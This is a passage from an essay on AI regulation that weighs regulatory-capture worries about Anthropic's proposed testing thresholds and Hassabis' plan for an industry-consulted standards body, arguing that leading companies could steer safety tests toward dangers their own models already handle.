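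Such thresholds partly address the suspicion that leading companies want regulation to keep out competitors. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would gain most from the rules Amodei proposes. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would control the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt a small start-up, but a growing rival would have to pay for testing just as it began to compete with the leaders.

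The suspicion is more justified when it is about who designs the tests. Hassabis proposes that the standards body develop its first tests in consultation with the leading companies, and he expects the industry to provide most of the body's funding. Those companies know the most about their models, so excluding them would make the tests worse. But they could also steer the tests towards dangers that their own models already handle well. A rule that accepted proofs would have the same problem, because the developer would usually write the specification, and the regulator would need its own experts to judge whether that specification was the right one.
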